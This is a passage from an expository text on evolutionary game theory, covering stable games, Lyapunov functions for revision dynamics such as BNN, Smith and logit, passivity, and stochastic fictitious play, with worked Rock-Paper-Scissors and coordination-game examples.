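Conversely, any x that satisfies this last inequality for all y is an equilibrium, even if the game is not stable. Applying the inequality at the state x + ε(y − x), a small step from x towards y, and dividing by ε gives (y − x)'F(x + ε(y − x)) ≤ 0. As ε goes to zero, this becomes the definition of equilibrium.

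In a stable game, the equilibria are thus exactly the states x with (y − x)'F(y) ≤ 0 for all y. For each y, this condition is linear in x, so the states that satisfy it form a half-space. The equilibrium set is the intersection of these half-spaces with the simplex, so it is convex. If the game is strictly stable, the inequality is strict for y ≠ x and there is only one equilibrium. The 1–2 coordination game has equilibria only at x = 0, 2/3 and 1. This set is not convex, which is another proof that the game is not stable.

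The table shows payoffs in three versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors at the state (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The last column gives the dot product of the payoff vector and the direction from that state to the centre.

| Win, loss | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product with direction to centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | −0.3 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 0.063 |
| 1, 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.063 |

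In good Rock-Paper-Scissors, the payoff vector makes an acute angle with the direction from the current state to the equilibrium. The angle is a right angle in the standard game and obtuse in the bad game.

### Games with separate roles

Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that a stable game must be null stable if no population's payoffs depend on its own composition, so strict stability requires interaction within a population. With two populations, let z = (u, v) be a displacement of both. Since neither population affects its own payoffs, every term of z'DF(x)z contains one entry of u and one entry of v, and replacing u by −u reverses the sign of the whole expression. Stability requires both values to be at most zero, so both are zero. With more populations, the average of z'DF(x)z over all choices of sign for each population's displacement is zero. Stability rules out positive values, so every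 value must be zero.

Two-player games with separate roles are the main case. For these games, stability therefore amounts to being null stable, and Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that the null stable ones are just the zero-sum games, up to strategic equivalence. Hawk-Dove illustrates how much depends on who meets whom. If Hawks and Doves from one population meet only members of another, and the shares of Hawks change by a and b, the stability product is −4ab. It is negative if both shares rise and positive if one rises while the other falls, so the game is not stable. If agents meet their own population with probability p and the other one otherwise, the product becomes

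−2p(a² + b²) − 4(1 − p)ab,

and the game is strictly stable once p exceeds ½.

Stability also depends on the units of each player's payoffs. If player 2's stakes in Matching Pennies are three times player 1's, the game is no longer stable, although the best replies and the path of the best response dynamic don't change. Dividing player 2's payoffs by three makes the game null stable again.

### Rosen's games, monotone operators and the name

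Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) studied a similar inequality for finitely many players, each choosing a point in a convex set, with a payoff concave in that choice. Let g(x) be the vector of slopes of each player's payoff with respect to that player's own choice. The game is diagonally strictly concave if (y − x)'(g(y) − g(x)) < 0 whenever x and y differ, and under mild further conditions it has a unique equilibrium. For example, suppose two firms with no costs choose quantities q₁ and q₂ and sell at the price 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's slope is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ and firm 2's is 12 − 2q₂ − q₁. The inequality holds, and each firm produces 4 units in the only equilibrium.

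The two classes overlap in games with separate roles, where g equals F if each population's mixture of strategies is treated as one player's mixed strategy. Rosen's strict condition never holds in these games, because a player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own mixed strategy and the product can therefore only be zero. The two settings differ within a single population. If the Hawk-Dove population were one player, it would maximize its average payoff, 1 − 2h², by choosing no Hawks. Individual agents ignore their effect on others, and their equilibrium is h = ½.

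A map G is a monotone operator if (y − x)'(G(y) − G(x)) is never negative, so a game is stable when −F is monotone. Monotone operators are used well beyond game theory, and George Minty and others had already worked out results such as the convexity of the solution set in the theory of variational inequalities. Hofbauer and Sandholm use "monotonicity" of a dynamic for conditions such as positive correlation, which are separate from monotonicity of the payoffs.

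Hofbauer and Sandholm already used the name "stable games" in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (2005). Sandholm later preferred "contractive", because of what happens when two copies of a population follow the projection dynamic from different starting points. While both states x and y are inside the simplex, the squared distance between them changes at the rate

2(y − x)'(F(y) − F(x)),

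which is never positive in a stable game. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 3 and l = 2, the distance shrinks like e^(−t/2), and in the standard game it stays constant. Anderson and colleagues use "monotone" as the more accurate description, while *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026) treats "contractive" and "stable" as synonyms.

### A unique equilibrium is not enough

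Stability is a condition on a game's payoffs, but whether play converges also depends on how agents revise their strategies. A unique equilibrium does not guarantee convergence either. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that most of the games theorists use to illustrate non-convergence have only one equilibrium. One example is bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, which has a triangular cycle under the best response dynamic. Another is James Jordan's three-player version of Matching Pennies, in which player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) cites Jordan's game and Shapley's as cases in which play converges to a cycle through pure strategy profiles.

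Even strict stability does not guarantee convergence under every rule. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, construct a strictly stable game with three strategies whose equilibrium is unstable under a modified replicator dynamic. Up to constants added to its columns, their game is good Rock-Paper-Scissors with w ≈ 2.89 and l ≈ 2.44. Under the ordinary replicator dynamic, the population converges to the centre. The modified rule adds a smoothed, delayed record of recent payoffs to each strategy's accumulated payoff. When payoffs oscillate quickly, this record lags more than a quarter of a cycle behind them and reinforces the oscillation. Near the equilibrium, the oscillations grow by about 5 per cent per unit of time.

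## Which dynamics converge in stable games

A smooth dynamic with positive correlation can cycle in a stable game, though not in a potential game. At every state of a stable game, the payoff vector makes at most a right angle with the direction to the equilibrium, and a dynamic with positive correlation moves at an acute angle to the payoff vector. These two angles can add up to more than a right angle, so the population can move away from the equilibrium.

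Hofbauer and Sandholm constructed a dynamic in which the population cycles for ever. They then identified a further condition on the revision protocol, integrability, that rules out such cycles.

### A rule that cycles

Their example modifies the BNN dynamic in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. Under BNN, agents switch to each strategy at a rate equal to its excess payoff (its payoff minus the average) if that is positive. The example multiplies each strategy's rate by a factor that depends on the excess payoff of the strategy it beats. For Scissors, which beats Paper, the factor is 1 if Paper's excess payoff is zero or less, ε² if it is at least ε, and falls linearly in between. The factors for Rock and Paper work the same way. With ε = 0.1, agents switch to Scissors at a hundredth of the usual rate when Paper's excess payoff is 0.1 or more.

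The modified rule still has positive correlation and Nash stationarity, since agents switch only to strategies with payoffs above the average, and always do so at some positive rate. But it can move the state away from the centre. Suppose that 30 per cent of agents play Rock, 60 per cent Paper and 10 per cent Scissors. The payoffs are −0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. BNN moves the state in the direction (−0.15, −0.10, 0.25), and the squared distance from the centre falls at the rate 0.16. Under the modified rule, the switch rate to Scissors drops from 0.3 to 0.003 while the rate to Paper stays at 0.2. The direction becomes (−0.061, 0.078, −0.017), so Scissors loses users although it has the highest payoff, and the squared distance from the centre rises at the rate 0.05. Positive correlation still holds, because the product of this direction with the payoff vector is 0.04.

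The population therefore keeps moving towards the Paper corner until Paper's payoff has almost fallen to the average, and only then turns towards Scissors. The same delay occurs near the other two corners, so the path stays close to the edge of the triangle.

Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that the path never spirals in by following it for a third of a circuit, from a state where Paper and Scissors are equally common to the next state where Rock and Scissors are equally common. With ε = 0.1, a population that starts with 50 per cent Rock and 25 per cent each of Paper and Scissors has at least 52.3 per cent Paper at the end of that third. By symmetry, it has at least 54.7 per cent Scissors after the next third, and the lower bound keeps rising towards 61.1 per cent. The path therefore stays in a ring around the centre that contains no rest point, so by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem it must approach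 a closed orbit.

The proof holds for every ε below 0.1094. As ε shrinks, the set of starting points from which the population might still reach the centre shrinks to the centre itself. The game in the proof is only null stable, but in simulations with ε = 0.1, Hofbauer and Sandholm also found cycles from most starting points in a strictly stable version, where a win gives a payoff of 3 and a loss gives −2.

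### What integrability asks of agents

Under the BNN, best response and logit dynamics, the rate at which agents switch to strategy j does not depend on the strategy they are leaving. Hofbauer and Sandholm call such rules target dynamics. If τⱼ is the switch rate to j and T is the sum of these rates, the equation of motion becomes

ẋⱼ = τⱼ − Txⱼ.

The state heads straight for the target τ/T, and the larger T is, the faster it moves. Hofbauer and Sandholm also assume that the rates depend only on the excess payoffs F̂. Multiplying the equation of motion by the payoffs then gives

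ẋ'F = Σⱼ τⱼFⱼ − T·x'F = Σⱼ τⱼF̂ⱼ.

Positive correlation therefore holds if Σⱼ τⱼF̂ⱼ is positive whenever some strategy pays more than the average.

A protocol is integrable if its rates are the partial derivatives of a single function γ of the excess payoffs, called the revision potential. For smooth rates, this means that a small rise in Paper's excess payoff changes the switch rate to Scissors by as much as an equal rise in Scissors' excess payoff changes the switch rate to Paper. This holds if each strategy's rate depends only on its own excess payoff, as under BNN, where γ = ½Σᵢ[F̂ᵢ]₊². Hofbauer and Sandholm call such protocols separable. The modified rule is not integrable because, when Paper's excess payoff is between 0 and ε, a small rise in it lowers the switch rate to Scissors, but Scissors' excess payoff has no effect on the switch rate to Paper.

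Hofbauer and Sandholm took the condition from Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's work on repeated games, where it helps ensure that a player does as well in the long run as with the best fixed strategy. In behavioural terms, they say, it means roughly that the weight an agent gives to one strategy should on average give no information about how well the other strategies are doing. Under the modified rule, however, a low weight on Scissors despite its high payoff is a sign that Paper is doing well.

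Standard Rock-Paper-Scissors shows what integrability contributes geometrically. Let c be the centre of the simplex, and let x travel once around a circle centred on c. The payoff vector at x is always tangent to the circle. It turns as x goes round, and each small change in it points from x towards c. If α is the angle travelled, then

dF/dα = −√3(x − c).

If the protocol is integrable, τ'(dF/dα) is the rate at which γ changes along the circle. Since γ returns to its initial value after a full circuit, these changes must add up to zero, so the average of τ'(x − c) over the circle is zero. The outward part of the motion is

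ẋ'(x − c) = τ'(x − c) − T|x − c|²,

and the average of the right-hand side is negative. An integrable rule may move the state outwards at some points of the circle, but on average over the circle it moves it inwards. The modified rule avoids this constraint by suppressing switches to Scissors just where they would turn the population back towards the centre.

### The proof for excess payoff dynamics

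The general theorem covers target dynamics with smooth enough rates that depend only on excess payoffs, satisfy the condition for positive correlation and are integrable. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that under every such dynamic, in every stable game with differentiable payoffs, the population converges to the set of Nash equilibria from any starting point. The Lyapunov function is the revision potential itself, evaluated at the current excess payoffs:

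Γ(x) = γ(F̂(x)).

Since τ is the gradient of γ, Γ changes at the rate Σᵢ τᵢ·dF̂ᵢ/dt. The excess payoff of strategy i is Fᵢ − x'F, so its rate of change is Ḟᵢ − x'Ḟ − ẋ'F. Multiplying by τᵢ and adding up gives

Γ̇ = (τ − Tx)'Ḟ − T·ẋ'F = ẋ'DF(x)ẋ − T·ẋ'F.

The last step substitutes ẋ = τ − Tx and Ḟ = DF(x)ẋ into the time derivative of Γ, which gives Γ̇ = ẋ'DF(x)ẋ − T·ẋ'F. The first term is never positive because the game is stable. The second term, −T·ẋ'F, is never positive because of positive correlation, and it is negative unless the population is at rest. The rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria, so Γ decreases at every other state.

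Under the BNN dynamic, Γ changes at the rate ẋ'DF(x)ẋ − Tẋ'F. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors at x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), only Paper has a positive excess payoff, 0.5, so T = 0.5 and Γ = ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. Because the game is null stable, ẋ'DF(x)ẋ is zero, and since ẋ'F = 0.25, Γ falls at the rate 0.125. If the payoffs are instead 3 for a win and −2 for a loss, Γ is 0.88 at the same state and falls at the rate 3.11, of which 0.76 comes from ẋ'DF(x)ẋ.

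The proof also shows why the theorem can fail in a game that is not stable. Near an equilibrium with all strategies in use, ẋ'DF(x)ẋ is typically proportional to the square of the distance from the equilibrium and T·ẋ'F to its cube, so the sign of ẋ'DF(x)ẋ determines whether Γ rises or falls. In bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, ẋ'DF(x)ẋ is positive, and Γ rises near the centre.

In the standard game, where only the cubic term remains, convergence is slow. Under BNN, ẋ'F equals 2Γ and T is at least √(2Γ), so Γ falls at a rate of at least (2Γ)^(3/2). If the population starts at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), its largest excess payoff is therefore at most 1/(2 + t) at time t. Since T is also at most √2 times √(2Γ), this payoff falls no faster than a multiple of 1/t.

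### Best response

The best response dynamic is discontinuous, so the theorem does not apply directly, but its revision potential is simple. The largest excess payoff, as a function of all the excess payoffs, has the partial derivative 1 for the best strategy and 0 for the others, and those are the switch rates of agents who always choose the best strategy. The Lyapunov function is therefore

G(x) = maxᵢ F̂ᵢ(x),

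the amount an average agent could gain by switching to the best strategy. It is the one-population counterpart of the gap that shrinks in zero-sum games with two populations. Here T = 1, and ẋ'F is the best payoff minus the average, which is G itself. The formula for Γ̇ becomes

Ġ = ẋ'DF(x)ẋ − G ≤ −G.

It holds at almost all times. When two strategies tie for best, the largest excess payoff may have no derivative, and Hofbauer and Sandholm need a more careful argument there.

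In a stable game, G therefore shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, ẋ'DF(x)ẋ is zero, so G shrinks exactly as e⁻ᵗ. Starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where G is 0.5, it falls to 0.18 after one unit of time and 0.003 after five. The bound for BNN is still 0.14 after five units.

### Comparing strategies in pairs

Under the Smith dynamic, an agent compares an alternative with its current strategy, so the switch rate depends on both and the rule is not a target dynamic. Smith proved in 1984 that his dynamic converges to equilibrium in every stable game. Hofbauer and Sandholm extended the result to some pairwise comparison dynamics, in which agents switch from i to j at a positive rate if and only if j has the higher payoff. All pairwise comparison dynamics satisfy positive correlation and Nash stationarity and so converge in potential games, but some do not converge in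 stable games.

Convergence can fail because the switch rate may depend on the strategy an agent is leaving. Suppose that Paper has the highest payoff, Rock has a slightly higher payoff than Scissors, and Rock users switch to Paper a hundred times as readily as Scissors users do. The population then abandons Rock much faster than Scissors, even though Scissors has the lowest payoff. Hofbauer and Sandholm rule this out with a condition they call impartiality, under which the rate of switching from i to j may depend only on the payoff difference Fⱼ − Fᵢ and on the new strategy j. The Smith protocol, with rates [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊, is impartial.

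For the Smith dynamic, the Lyapunov function is

Ψ(x) = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊².

In general, the integral of the switch rate over payoff differences from 0 to Fⱼ − Fᵢ replaces ½[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊². Ψ is an average over agents, where each user of strategy i contributes the sum of these integrals over all strategies with higher payoffs. With the terms ½[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊², at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where the payoffs are −0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, a Rock user contributes ½ × 0.7² = 0.245, a Scissors user contributes ½(0.1² + 0.8²) = 0.325, and a Paper user contributes nothing, so Ψ = 0.6 × 0.245 + 0.1 × 0.325 ≈ 0.18.

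An agent who switches to a better strategy lowers this average, because each remaining alternative is less attractive compared with the new strategy than with the old one. This requires impartiality, since otherwise different functions might apply to the agent before and after the switch. In the example, switching lowers Ψ at the rate 0.41 × 0.245 + 0.09 × 0.325 = 0.13. Changes in payoffs contribute ẋ'DF(x)ẋ, which is never positive in a stable game and is zero in this example.

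### Six Lyapunov functions

The table lists the functions that Hofbauer and Sandholm give for the six standard dynamics. The values are for the state (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with η = 0.5 for logit. The logit function resembles the best response function plus a term for the noise. The equilibrium, here the centre, is written c.

| Dynamic | Lyapunov function | Value when a win pays 1 and a loss costs 1 | Its rate of change | Rate of change when a win pays 3 and a loss costs 2 |
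|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN | ½ Σᵢ [F̂ᵢ]₊² | 0.125 | −0.125 | −3.11 |
| Best response | maxᵢ F̂ᵢ | 0.500 | −0.500 | −1.76 |
| Logit | η ln Σᵢ exp(F̂ᵢ/η) + η Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ | 0.236 | −0.440 | −1.79 |
| Smith | ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊² | 0.180 | −0.130 | −3.95 |
| Replicator | Σᵢ cᵢ ln(cᵢ/xᵢ) | 0.241 | 0 | −0.063 |
| Projection | Σᵢ (xᵢ − cᵢ)² | 0.127 | 0 | −0.127 |

The replicator and projection dynamics have a weaker convergence guarantee. Their Lyapunov functions measure distance from the equilibrium c and do not involve payoffs. Under the replicator dynamic, the relative entropy in the table changes at the rate (x − c)'F(x), and under the projection dynamic, the squared distance changes at twice that rate while the state is inside the simplex. In a strictly stable game, (x − c)'F(x) is negative away from the equilibrium, so both dynamics converge, provided that the replicator dynamic starts with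 all strategies in use. In a null stable game whose equilibrium uses every strategy, (x − c)'F(x) is zero at every state, so the equilibrium is only Lyapunov stable and closed orbits like those in Rock-Paper-Scissors can occur. The functions for the other four dynamics keep falling even in this case, since their rates of change include a negative term that does not depend on how payoffs respond to the state.

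Hofbauer and Sandholm add that, under these two dynamics, convergence may be lost if the protocol changes slightly. The other theorems hold for whole families of rules.

Outside stable games, the same functions can still help prove convergence near a particular equilibrium. In a regular evolutionarily stable state, every unused strategy earns strictly less than those in use. Both corners of the 1–2 coordination game are examples. *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010) proves that such a state attracts all nearby states under the best response dynamic, every impartial pairwise comparison dynamic and every separable excess payoff dynamic. Earlier results cover imitative rules.

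### What agents still have to gain

The Lyapunov functions in the table look unrelated, and Hofbauer and Sandholm had to find one for each family of dynamics. Zusai (2018), in *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*, objects that integrability is a mathematical condition with no clear economic meaning. He instead assumes that agents would always choose the best strategy if they could do so freely, but face costs and constraints. When an agent gets an opportunity to revise, the available alternatives and the switching cost are random. The agent switches to the best available alternative if its payoff exceeds that of the current strategy by enough to cover the cost, and otherwise does not switch.

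If all strategies are available and switching is free, this is the best response dynamic. If a single alternative is available, chosen at random, and the cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it is the Smith dynamic, up to a constant factor. A payoff difference of 0.7 covers the cost with probability 0.7, so the switch rate is proportional to the difference. The expected net gain is the integral of 0.7 − q over costs q from 0 to 0.7, or 0.245, which is what a Rock user contributed to Ψ in the example above. The Lyapunov function for the Smith dynamic is therefore the average net gain that agents can expect from revising, again up to a constant factor. For the best response dynamic, the average net gain is the largest excess payoff.

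Let G be the average gain from switching, net of switching costs, under any rule of Zusai's type. Agents who switch have less left to gain afterwards, which can only lower G. Payoffs also change as agents switch, and Zusai shows that this adds exactly ẋ'Ḟ to the rate of change of G. This term equals ẋ'DF(x)ẋ, which is never positive in a stable game. G therefore falls until no agent has anything to gain after costs. G has to be net of costs because the average gain before costs can rise even in a stable game.

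The argument requires that the chance of finding an alternative does not depend on how many agents use it, which is not true of imitation. Suppose two strategies have payoffs of 1 and 0 regardless of what the population does, and a share x of agents use the better one. An imitator using the worse strategy meets a user of the better one with probability x and, with the same random costs as before, would gain 0.5 on average from switching. The average net gain across the population is therefore ½x(1 − x). It rises from 0.045 at x = 0.1 to 0.125 at x = 0.5, because the better strategy becomes easier to find, and then falls.

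Zusai also assumes that, for any group of strategies, all agents using strategies outside the group have the same chance of finding at least one strategy in it. For pairwise comparison, this assumption takes the place of impartiality. His class excludes the modified BNN rule that cycles in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Excess payoff and logit-type rules fit once he changes how he defines an agent's current strategy. The class also includes rules that nobody had shown to converge, such as one in which the switch rate depends only on how the strategies rank by payoff.

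The same reasoning shows that if z'DF(x)z is positive for all nonzero z at an isolated equilibrium x where every strategy is in use, then x is not Lyapunov stable under any rule of this type. The centre of bad Rock-Paper-Scissors is therefore unstable under both the Smith and the best response dynamics. The stability of such an equilibrium can differ between these rules only if z'DF(x)z is positive for some directions z and negative or zero for others.

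### Passivity

Electrical engineers had long used a general method for proving that connected systems are stable. A circuit component is passive if it has no power source of its own, so its stored energy never rises by more than the energy supplied to it. When two passive circuits are connected, their total stored energy cannot rise. *Population Games, Stable Games, and Passivity* (Fox and Shamma, 2013) applies this idea to evolution in games by treating the game and the dynamic as two components connected in a loop. The game turns the path of the population state into a path of payoffs, and the dynamic turns that path back into a path of states.

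Let π(t) be any stream of payoff vectors, whether or not it comes from a game. The product ẋ'π̇ of the two rates of change takes the place of the power supply. A dynamic is δ-passive if it has a storage function L, depending on the state and the current payoffs and never negative, such that

L̇ ≤ ẋ'π̇ for every payoff stream.

In a stable game, ẋ'π̇ = ẋ'DF(x)ẋ ≤ 0, so L cannot rise. Up to added constants, the storage functions are Hofbauer and Sandholm's Lyapunov functions, reinterpreted. In their proof for excess payoff dynamics, Γ̇ = ẋ'Ḟ − T·ẋ'F holds for any payoff stream, and only the last step uses the stability of the game. Fox and Shamma show that impartial pairwise comparison dynamics are δ-passive, as are integrable excess payoff dynamics with positive correlation. Zusai proves the same for his rules.

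The separation allows the game to be replaced by a system that has memory. Fox and Shamma consider agents who respond to a moving average of past payoffs, and agents who extrapolate recent trends. For payoffs Ax + b with A symmetric and negative definite, the modified payoffs still satisfy the condition that corresponds to stability. Fox and Shamma also consider contrarian agents, who value a strategy less in proportion to its rise in popularity over a fixed period. With these agents, if the underlying game is strictly stable, the integral of the population's squared speed over all time is finite under every δ-passive dynamic. This holds for a period of any length, although delays often destabilize otherwise well-behaved systems.

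*Dissipativity* generalizes passivity by allowing other measures of the energy supplied, and it also relaxes the condition on the game. *Dissipativity Tools for Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Population Games* (2020) uses it to prove convergence in "weighted contraction" games, a wider class than stable games. The main example is a road network that human drivers share with autonomous vehicles. One can check whether a given game qualifies by solving a convex optimization problem numerically, without searching for a Lyapunov function by hand.

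The replicator dynamic satisfies a different version of passivity. For any fixed state y and any payoff stream, the relative entropy Σᵢ yᵢ ln(yᵢ/xᵢ) changes at the rate (x − y)'π under the replicator dynamic. Relative entropy therefore acts as stored energy, with supply (x − y)'π instead of ẋ'π̇. *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma, 2025) proves that every rule that is passive in this sense has finite regret, meaning that the total payoff an agent would have gained by using the best fixed strategy throughout stays below a fixed bound. For the replicator dynamic, this follows because relative entropy is never negative and so cannot fall by more than its initial value. Starting from shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, regret never exceeds ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Finite regret does not guarantee convergence, since the population circles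 forever under the replicator dynamic in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

*Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* makes the replicator dynamic converge by adding the output of a filter to the accumulated payoffs that determine the shares. In the example for Rock-Paper-Scissors, the filter adds two fading records of past payoffs, one that decays at rate 1 and one at rate 2. Near the centre, the deviation from equilibrium then shrinks by about 31 per cent per unit of time. More generally, in every stable game, an isolated equilibrium with all strategies in use attracts nearby states if the filter is strictly passive. This means that when payoffs oscillate, the filter's output is always less than a quarter of a cycle out of step with them.

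Global convergence is harder to prove. The same work proves it for strictly stable games with a symmetric payoff matrix, which are also potential games. In one example, drivers choose among three routes and settle at shares of 4/11, 6/11 and 1/11, where every route takes the same time. If the accumulated payoffs also fade, convergence is exponential but to a slightly different state, much as under the logit dynamic.

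Fox and Shamma conjectured that passivity is also necessary, meaning that every dynamic without it is unstable in some generalized stable game, possibly one with memory. Mabrok and Shamma (2016), in *Passivity Analysis of Higher Order Evolutionary Dynamics and Population Games*, show how to construct such a game for a dynamic that lacks a passivity property. Their games need memory, so their result does not rule out a dynamic that lacks passivity but is stable in all ordinary stable games. Abdelraouf and colleagues ruled this out for replicator dynamics with a filter in August 2026. They showed that for every filter that is not passive, some strictly stable game with a fixed payoff matrix has an unstable equilibrium. Their three-strategy game is one example. The necessary and sufficient conditions for these dynamics now differ only for filters that are passive but not strictly so. Both conditions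 concern states near the equilibrium, and whether these dynamics converge from every starting point in games with an asymmetric payoff matrix remains open.

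## Learning from noisy payoffs

The logit dynamic converges in every stable game, but it is based on a particular formula for agents' errors. Hofbauer and Sandholm showed that if agents choose the strategy that looks best after random shocks to payoffs, nearly any distribution of the shocks gives the same convergence results. They proved this first for a few players who learn by repeating a game and then for large populations.

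### Stochastic fictitious play

Under fictitious play, even if the frequencies of past choices converge to a mixed equilibrium, behaviour does not, because a best response is almost always a single strategy and players keep switching from one to another. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps proposed stochastic fictitious play as a remedy in 1993. Every payoff receives a new random shock in each round, and players best-respond to the past frequencies after seeing their own shocks. The idea comes from John Harsanyi, who in 1973 interpreted a mixed strategy as the behaviour of a player who reacts to small influences that opponents cannot see.

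Suppose player 2 in Matching Pennies has shown heads in 60 of 100 rounds. Player 1 then expects a payoff of 0.2 from heads and −0.2 from tails. Without payoff shocks, player 1 chooses heads with certainty. With shocks that produce the logit rule at noise level 0.5, player 1 chooses heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.4/0.5)) = 0.69. If player 1 has played heads in half of the 100 rounds, the next round moves that share up or down by 0.5/101, and raises it by 0.19/101 on average.

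In general, let z be the players' frequencies after t rounds, and let B̃(z) be the probabilities with which they choose their strategies in the next round. The frequencies change on average by (B̃(z) − z)/(t + 1). Measuring time by the logarithm of t removes the shrinking factor, and the average motion follows

ẋ = B̃(x) − x,

the perturbed best response dynamic. Unlike the best response dynamic, it is smooth and has exactly one solution from each starting point.

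Stochastic approximation relates a random process with shrinking steps to the equation for its average motion. The process need not end up where solutions of the equation do. On Sandholm's circle, every solution runs clockwise to the only rest point, but a random process with the same average motion eventually jumps past that point and starts another circuit, so it keeps returning to every part of the circle forever.

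Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch identified the chain recurrent states as the right set of possible limits. A state is chain recurrent if one can return to it by following the equation and making occasional jumps, no matter how small the jumps must be. On the circle, every state is chain recurrent. To prove that stochastic fictitious play converges, one must therefore show that the only chain recurrent states of the perturbed best response dynamic are its rest points, or that the process avoids any others.

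### Random shocks as a cost of concentrating play

The choice probabilities B̃ are usually complicated integrals over the distribution of the shocks, which makes the equation hard to analyse directly. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, got around this with a theorem about individual choice. An agent faces payoffs π₁, …, πₙ, adds a random shock to each and picks the strategy with the highest total. The shocks may be correlated and may have different distributions, as long as they have a positive density everywhere and the resulting choice probabilities C(π) vary smoothly. For every such distribution, there is a function V of mixed strategies such that

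C(π) maximizes y'π − V(y) over all mixed strategies y.

The agent behaves as if it chooses a mixed strategy y directly to maximize its expected payoff minus V(y). The function V is strictly convex and becomes infinitely steep at the boundary of the simplex, so the agent plays every strategy with positive probability.

The proof first shows that ∂Cᵢ/∂πⱼ = ∂Cⱼ/∂πᵢ. Suppose the payoff to strategy j rises by a small amount δ. The agent switches from i to j exactly when i was the best choice and led j by less than δ. If the payoff to i rises instead, the agent switches from j to i exactly when j was the best choice and led i by less than δ. For small δ, both cases are near-ties for first place between i and j, and they have the same probability. This symmetry makes C the gradient of a function W. W(π) is the agent's expected payoff from the best choice, including the shock, and it is convex. Setting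 V(y) equal to the maximum of y'π − W(π) over all π gives the required cost, since the gradients of V and W are inverses of each other.

The symmetry is the integrability condition from Hofbauer and Sandholm's work on excess payoff dynamics, but their theorem about those dynamics does not apply here because errors can cause positive correlation to fail.

Both descriptions have an explicit form for the logit rule. The shocks are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, and the cost is V(y) = η Σ yᵢ ln yᵢ, which is the noise level η times negative entropy. With two strategies and a payoff lead d for the first, the agent sets the marginal cost η ln(y/(1 − y)) equal to d, which gives y = 1/(1 + exp(−d/η)). In the Matching Pennies example, d = 0.4 and η = 0.5. If the worse strategy's payoff is set to zero, payoff minus cost is 0.400 for choosing heads with certainty, 0.547 for an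 even split and 0.586 for choosing heads with the logit probability of 0.69.

The converse of the theorem is false. The cost function V(y) = −Σ ln yᵢ, which Harsanyi used for another purpose, does not correspond to any distribution of shocks if there are four or more strategies. With random shocks, a rise in j's payoff reduces the probability of choosing i by less when k's payoff is higher, because k is then already chosen in some of the cases where i and j are nearly tied. Under Harsanyi's function, the reduction is larger when k's payoff is higher if i, j and k are all rare. Hofbauer and Sandholm also proved that, among rules in which choice probabilities are proportional to an increasing function of each strategy's own payoff, only logit can be generated by random shocks or by a cost function of the kind in the theorem.

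### The logit rule in the 1–2 coordination game

The rest points of the perturbed best response dynamic are generally not Nash equilibria. In the 1–2 coordination game, let x be the share of agents playing strategy 1, whose payoff lead is 3x − 2. The rest points of the logit dynamic solve

x = 1/(1 + exp((2 − 3x)/η)).

| Noise η | Rest points | Limit if 90 per cent start on strategy 1 |
|---|---|---|
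| none (Nash equilibria) | 0, 0.667, 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.694, 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.000, 0.735, 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 0.3 | 0.001, 0.815, 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 0.4 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| 10 | 0.486 | 0.486 |

At noise 1, almost a fifth of the population plays strategy 1, although it earns 0.20 and strategy 2 earns 1.61. At noise 0.1, the outer two rest points are very close to Nash equilibria, but the middle one has moved from 0.667 to 0.694. At the mixed equilibrium, where two thirds of the population play strategy 1, both strategies earn the same, so logit agents would split evenly between them. Strategy 1 has to earn more than strategy 2 to keep more than half of the population. *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets* (2014) makes the general point that simple reinforcement learners whose choices depend only on expected payoffs cannot settle at a mixed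 equilibrium. The exception is an equilibrium that matches the probabilities their choice rule gives to strategies with equal payoffs, such as the even split in Matching Pennies.

The middle rest point is unstable and separates the two basins of attraction, so by shifting it, noise can also change which equilibrium the population approaches. Suppose 68 per cent of agents play strategy 1. Its payoff is 0.68 and that of strategy 2 is 0.64, so without noise everyone would end up playing strategy 1. At noise 0.1, only 60 per cent of revising agents choose strategy 1, so its share falls and the population ends up playing strategy 2.

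The upper two rest points meet and vanish when the noise reaches about 0.32. A population that starts with 90 per cent on strategy 1 therefore ends up in the worse equilibrium at noise 0.3, with an average payoff of 0.89, but near the better one at noise 0.4, with an average payoff of 1.97. Above about 0.32, the function that the logit dynamic climbs has a single peak, although it does not become concave until the noise reaches 0.75.

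As the shocks shrink to zero, the rest points can converge only to Nash equilibria. Economists call these rest points quantal response equilibria, a term Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, and use them to explain systematic departures from Nash equilibrium in experiments.

### Lyapunov functions for three classes

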